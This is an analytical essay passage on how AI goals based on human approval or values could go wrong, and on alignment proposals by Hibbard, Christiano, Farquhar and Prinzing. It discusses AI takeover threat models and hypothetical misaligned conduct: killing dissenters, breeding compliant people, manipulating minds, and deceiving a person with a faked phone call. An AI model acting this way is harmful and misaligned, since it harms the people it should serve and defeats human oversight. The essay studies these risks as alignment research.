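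Brian Tomasik's essay on near misses, on the website Reducing Suffering, argues that an AI with almost the right values could cause much more suffering than one that maximises paperclips. A paperclip maximiser has no particular reason to create minds like ours, while an AI with nearly the right values may create a great many of them and get something wrong. In one of Tomasik's examples, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the creatures have severe mental illnesses.

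A goal about approval could go wrong in a similar way. Depression would probably make people approve less, so the AI would have a reason to cure it. But someone who constantly fears giving offence might approve more often than a calm person, so the AI would have a reason to leave that fear untreated, or to cause it in others.

In Tomasik's other, more extreme example, an AI has a perfect description of what people value, but a stray minus sign makes it pursue the opposite. He treats this as a toy case that engineers could guard against with error-correcting memory and independent checks. He expects much less suffering in the mental illness example, because there the AI isn't aiming at suffering.

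If he is right about near misses, research on aligning AI could make them more likely before it made them less likely. The risk would be highest somewhere between no alignment research, where an AI's goals would probably have nothing to do with people, and perfect alignment, where nothing would go wrong. That doesn't make alignment research a mistake, since it could also bring about a very good future.

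Tomasik doubts whether near misses are worse overall, but reaches no firm conclusion. An AI with nearly human values might at least avoid causing the worst kinds of agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser might simulate people in unbearable pain if the simulations were useful. A near miss might also misunderstand what consciousness is and create less of it.

The first of these doubts is little reassurance about human-response goals. An AI that wants clicks or smiles hasn't learned human morality almost correctly. It might object to agony no more than a paperclip maximiser would, and it would have a better reason to keep people alive.

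The AI's capability could also matter. *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that factory farms exist because people can't yet make meat from scratch as cheaply. Likewise, a very powerful AI could satisfy an odd preference about something like humans with substitutes, while a weaker one, only just able to defeat humanity, would have to use actual people. The essay concludes that if alignment is going to fail, a later failure would cause less suffering because AI would be more capable by then.

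This reasoning is plausible for loosely defined goals, though the essay acknowledges that the substitutes might suffer too. It works less well for a goal that only living humans can satisfy, because a more capable AI would still need them. Greater capability could, however, make painful side effects easier to remove. The essay also discusses the objection that a weaker AI might rebel and fail, warning people in time to prevent something worse.

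Human morality might not protect people enough, even if an AI learned it well. *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, a forum post about a paper of the same name, argues that aligning AI with people's current values could make their blind spots permanent. For example, many people who would never hurt a dog eat chickens raised for meat every week. An AI that had learned from them how to treat creatures kept for what they produce might see nothing wrong with the offices in *AI 2027*.

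## Which versions of the goal would leave people as they are?

An AI that wants as many approvals as possible gains by increasing the number of people and stripping down their lives. Its goal could instead concern the share of people who approve, a set number of approvals at which the AI can stop, or the approval of a few particular people.

Suppose an AI controls a town of 100 people, 90 of whom approve of it. It could leave them alone, kill the ten who disapprove, change those ten people's minds, or breed 900 more people who approve of everything.

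| Goal | Leave everyone alone | Kill the ten | Change the ten's minds | Breed 900 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total approvals | 90 | 90 | 100 | 990 |
| Share of living people who approve | 90% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| At least 90 approvals | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Share of the original 100 who approve | 90% | 90% | 100% | 90% |

If the AI wants the highest total approval, breeding more people who approve is easily its best option. Killing dissenters doesn't raise the total by itself, but the AI would still gain by giving their food and housing to people who approve.

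If the AI wants the highest average approval, killing people who disapprove directly raises its score, because 90 approvals from 100 people become 90 from 90. People who approve, but less than others do, would also be in danger. If three people's levels of approval are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8. Killing the least approving person raises it to 0.85, and killing the next raises it to 0.9. Killing anyone below the current average always raises it, so the AI could continue until only the most approving person is left. Hibbard's early rule of scoring the dead as maximally unhappy would prevent this, because the dead would still count in the average.

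A threshold looks safest in the table because the AI has already met it, but an AI that wants to be sure of 90 approvals a day still has a reason to keep people from changing their minds. If each of the 100 people independently has a 95% chance of approving on any given day, the AI will fall short on about 1.1% of days. Adding 20 similar people would reduce that risk to less than one in a trillion, and the original 100 might hardly notice.

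That calculation fails if many people stop approving at once. A strike, an epidemic or a rival AI could take away most of the AI's approvals, and 20 spare people would not make up the loss. To make success more certain, the AI would have to watch people, keep them from organising and perhaps remove their ability to refuse. Designers could let it stop once success was 99% likely. It would then not need a drastic plan, but it could still choose one. The threshold also gives the AI no reason to keep more than about a hundred of the world's eight billion people alive.

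A goal that names particular people protects them from being replaced by happier strangers, but not from being altered, and it might lead the AI to keep them alive long after they wanted to die. Everyone else would matter to the AI only if they affected the named people's responses. If the goal is Alice's approval, and she would withdraw it on learning that her sister was dead, the AI could look after the sister, or it could use fewer resources by letting her die and faking a weekly phone call so that Alice never found out.

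Changing dissenters' minds helps the AI under every one of these goals, even if it only makes meeting a threshold more certain. To remove that incentive, the goal has to refer to a judgement that the AI can't make more favourable by influencing the judge.

### People's judgement before the AI acts

Hibbard tried to do this in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), which replaced his earlier design. The paper describes two AIs. The first only observes, while many weaker AIs talk to people on its behalf. It builds a model of the world that includes a model of each person's values. The second acts in the world and uses those models to judge its possible actions.

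The designers list everyone alive when they create the second AI. To evaluate a possible future, this AI takes its model of each listed person, as they were at the start, gives the model an interactive tour of that future and asks for a score between 0 and 1. It then maximises

U = [f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(u_N)] / N

where N is the number of people on the list, u₁ is the first person's score, and so on. The function f rises more steeply at low scores than at high ones. If f were the square root, raising someone's score from 0.1 to 0.2 would add about 0.13 to the sum, while raising someone else's from 0.8 to 0.9 would add only about 0.05. The AI therefore has most to gain by helping the people who are worst off.

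This removes the AI's reason to take any of the drastic options in the town. Breeding 900 admirers would add nobody to the list. Killing dissenters would leave them on it, and their earlier selves would presumably give a very low score to a future in which the AI had murdered them. Drugging them into agreement wouldn't help either, because the judges are models of them as they were before they took the drug.

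The scores come from models, so the AI doesn't need living people to supply them. People survive only because the models would give a low score to a future without people. Hibbard relied on this when he argued that every sane person gives human extinction nearly the lowest possible score, so the AI would never cause it.

But the models have to detect what has happened, and the tour covers a short stretch of time and shows only what a visitor could see and hear. A search through thousands of drafts finds the ones that a reward model overrates. A superintelligence choosing among billions of futures would likewise tend to find the ones that make the best tours, and a town full of machines that pass for people might score very well.

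Hibbard also acknowledged that he couldn't prove the design avoids all unintended behaviour, and that imagining a future differs from living in it. He left open whether the AI should update its list and its models. Without updates, a child born next year would matter only as far as the listed people cared about children. The AI would also keep serving opinions that people had abandoned, a fault that Carroll and colleagues found in goals based on initial values. With updates, the AI's influence on people would affect what it later tried to achieve.

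The paper won a safety prize from the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. In *“Human Compatible” and “Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors”* (2019), Hibbard wrote that people had largely forgotten the paper, but that he felt vindicated by similar ideas in a new book by Stuart Russell.

### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, proposed evaluating actions instead of futures. His *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks the action its operator would judge best on reflection.

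An approval-directed AI is easy to confuse with one that wants approval. The approval-directed AI predicts what the operator, as they are now, would think of an action, while the AI that wants approval predicts how pleased the operator will be afterwards. Brainwashing the operator might score 0 for the approval-directed AI and 1 for the other.

Christiano expected mistakes in this design to be fairly harmless. If the operator judged actions carelessly, the AI would behave carelessly too, but it wouldn't try to keep the operator careless. Even with a crude model of people, the AI could guess that they don't want to be killed.

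Obtaining the operator's judgement is harder. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes discusses two problems that the researcher Abram Demski raised. Even one person going about their day considers several plans a second, so no operator could check all of an AI's plans. The AI would need a learned imitation of the operator, which could be wrong in ways that matter. The operator's knowledge is also limited. A person who had never heard of a new nanotechnology technique couldn't say whether it was safe, and neither could an accurate imitation of that person.

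Byrnes thinks people show that something like approval-direction is possible. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest and enjoy the praise, but he imagines what Hugh would say about the trick and decides against it. Byrnes has no plan for building this into an AI, and he accepts that people like Alex sometimes go ahead with the trick anyway.

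The phrase "on reflection" is also a problem, because someone who thought about a question for a thousand years might stop caring much about the real world. Christiano therefore preferred something like a few hours of thought at a desk, which would keep the answer close to what the person already values. But a few hours may not be long enough to understand a superintelligence's plan.

An approval-directed AI would leave people as they are only if its operator wanted that. Ordinary training on ratings is also unlikely to produce such an AI reliably, because it would reward an AI that wanted approval at least as much.

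### Ignoring effects on people

Another approach avoids having to judge how people ought to change. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to harm it deliberately. Someone's political beliefs might be an example. An AI designed this way gets no credit for success it achieves by changing the delicate part. It evaluates each action as if that part would develop the way it would under some default behaviour.

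In the paper's example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing them seems to gain nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

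An AI that wants approval could treat people's tastes as delicate in the same way. In the earlier grooming example, it would value the later sessions by the tastes the person would have had without the grooming. Grooming would then be worth 29 instead of 87.5, which is less than the 60 for honest service.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had used, where showing people a topic makes them more interested in it. They tried three ways of estimating how tastes would have developed without the recommender's influence. All three slowed the change in users' tastes, lost little accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

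Tastes still changed, however. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they kept returning to the same topics. The method removes the AI's reason to change people on purpose, but doesn't give it a reason to avoid changing them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm, which they consider hard to prove. Assuming this would be very risky with a superintelligence that was rebuilding the planet.

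Much also depends on what designers count as delicate. If they included whether people are alive, the AI would have no reason to kill its critics. But it would also calculate as if everyone would go on living and approving no matter what it did, so it would have no reason to keep anyone alive, just as the agent on the path has no reason to pull the person out of the river.

### An AI that loves people

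Love differs from all these goals because it is supposed to be for the other person's sake. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, the philosopher Michael Prinzing proposes giving an AI of roughly human ability the final goal of loving humanity. As the AI became more intelligent, it would learn more about what love is and what love requires.

He means the kind of love between close friends and relatives, together with compassion for people in need. In surveys, people consistently associate the first kind with trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect. In another study, people found it contradictory to say that someone loved a person but did not care about that person's well-being for its own sake. A loving AI would therefore sometimes refuse requests. If Abe wanted it to ruin Bea, it would not help, because it would love Bea just as much.

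Prinzing argues that telling an AI to promote well-being would be too vague. The AI might maximise total well-being, raise the level of the worst-off person or bring everyone up to some threshold. He thinks love doesn't work by maximising and has limits. For example, a surgeon who killed a healthy man to save five others with his organs could hardly claim to have loved him.

Love also attaches to particular people. A father would not think it an improvement if someone replaced his daughter with a happier girl. He can also want her to grow up and change without wanting to make her easier to please. An AI with this attitude towards everyone alive would have a reason to keep them alive and to respect their refusals. Of the goals considered here, this one comes closest to keeping people recognisably themselves.

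It also leaves the most work undone, because Prinzing assumes that engineers have already solved the problem of giving an AI a concept such as love. Much of the argument between Hibbard and Yudkowsky was about that problem. Training an AI on displays of affection could instead produce one that liked to see affectionate behaviour, or that liked people to feel loved.

Even real love can go wrong if it comes with mistaken beliefs. Prinzing gives the example of a religious zealot who forcibly converts people for their own good. Prinzing expects a superintelligence to know better, partly because people mostly agree about which things are good for a person even when they disagree about why. But that agreement concerns ordinary lives. An AI could replace friendship with something that feels better if friendship is good for people only because it feels good, but not if it is good in itself. The AI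 would therefore have to settle why friendship is good, which is the kind of question people disagree about.

### Whether a little concern would be enough

A good version of the goal would be hard to instil, so people might have to depend on an AI that cared about them only slightly and mostly wanted other things. Christiano thinks even slight concern could be enough to save many of them, because an AI would gain little by killing everyone. He guessed in a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* that doing so could increase its resources by only a billionth to a trillionth.

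If keeping people alive takes so few resources, even a faint preference for it would be enough for an AI to do it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they doubt exist. He thinks an AI's preferences might form as messily as human ones, and that there are many ways it could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it.

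Leaving the Earth its normal sunlight would take about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. A trillionth of the Sun's total output is about 380 terawatts, roughly 20 times the power humanity uses.

Christiano still put the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover at about 50%. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then later lowered it to about 20%, partly because an AI might trade with other civilisations that wanted humans to survive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly expects large fractions of people to die but considers extinction unlikely. The people who made these guesses all describe them as rough or speculative.

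Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. They expect people to stop being useful to a superintelligence, since even one that kept people as trading partners could eventually use their atoms to make better partners. People's survival would depend on whether it cared about them in particular. They argue on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI built in a race is unlikely to care even slightly.

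Soares's best argument, made in his reply to Christiano, is that an AI that cared a little about something like humans would probably build an improved imitation of them. He called this slight concern moderately likely, but compared the AI to people who decide to preserve nature and then redesign it to suit their tastes or to end the suffering of wild animals. He therefore considers making an AI care slightly about people almost as hard as aligning it completely.

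Christiano has the stronger argument about resources. If an AI wants existing people to go on living, a weak preference would be enough, because sparing them would take few resources. But that doesn't make this preference any more likely than one for something that merely resembles people. An AI with a slight liking for approval could satisfy it with an office full of eager creatures, as in *AI 2027*, and this would take no more resources than sparing humanity.

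A commenter on Soares's essay suggested that an AI shaped by human culture might avoid this problem by learning to respect other beings' boundaries without being especially fond of them. It would not want to create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing humans alone, as it would intelligent octopuses. This seems a more promising source of protection than a weak desire for approval, because the AI could not respect a person's boundaries by making an imitation of that person.

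### Before and after the AI can do without people

While an AI needs people to run power stations, make chips and leave it switched on, it has a reason to treat them well whatever its final goal is. Even an AI that wanted high average approval would probably not kill its critics, because everyone else would object. Whether an AI cares about people will mainly show in its behavior once it no longer needs them.

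Christiano's figures apply to a very powerful AI. An AI barely able to take over might find it hard to make people harmless without killing them, or might carry out threats to make them give in. Several AIs fighting each other would be dangerous too. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion by perhaps a month, which would hardly matter to an AI with no rivals. But if a lead of a few days could determine which AI got most of the resources, an AI that cared slightly about people might decide not to accept the delay.

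Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Another participant in the discussion replied that a powerful AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using far less than a trillionth of its resources. Both could be right at different times, since the AI might kill most people before guarding them took so small a share of its resources.

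An AI that wanted approval from living people would have more reason than most AIs to avoid killing everyone during a takeover. But if its goal was to maximize total approval over time, it could recover from the deaths of almost everyone. A few thousand survivors would be enough to breed a new population, and the AI would probably choose the ones who were easiest to please.
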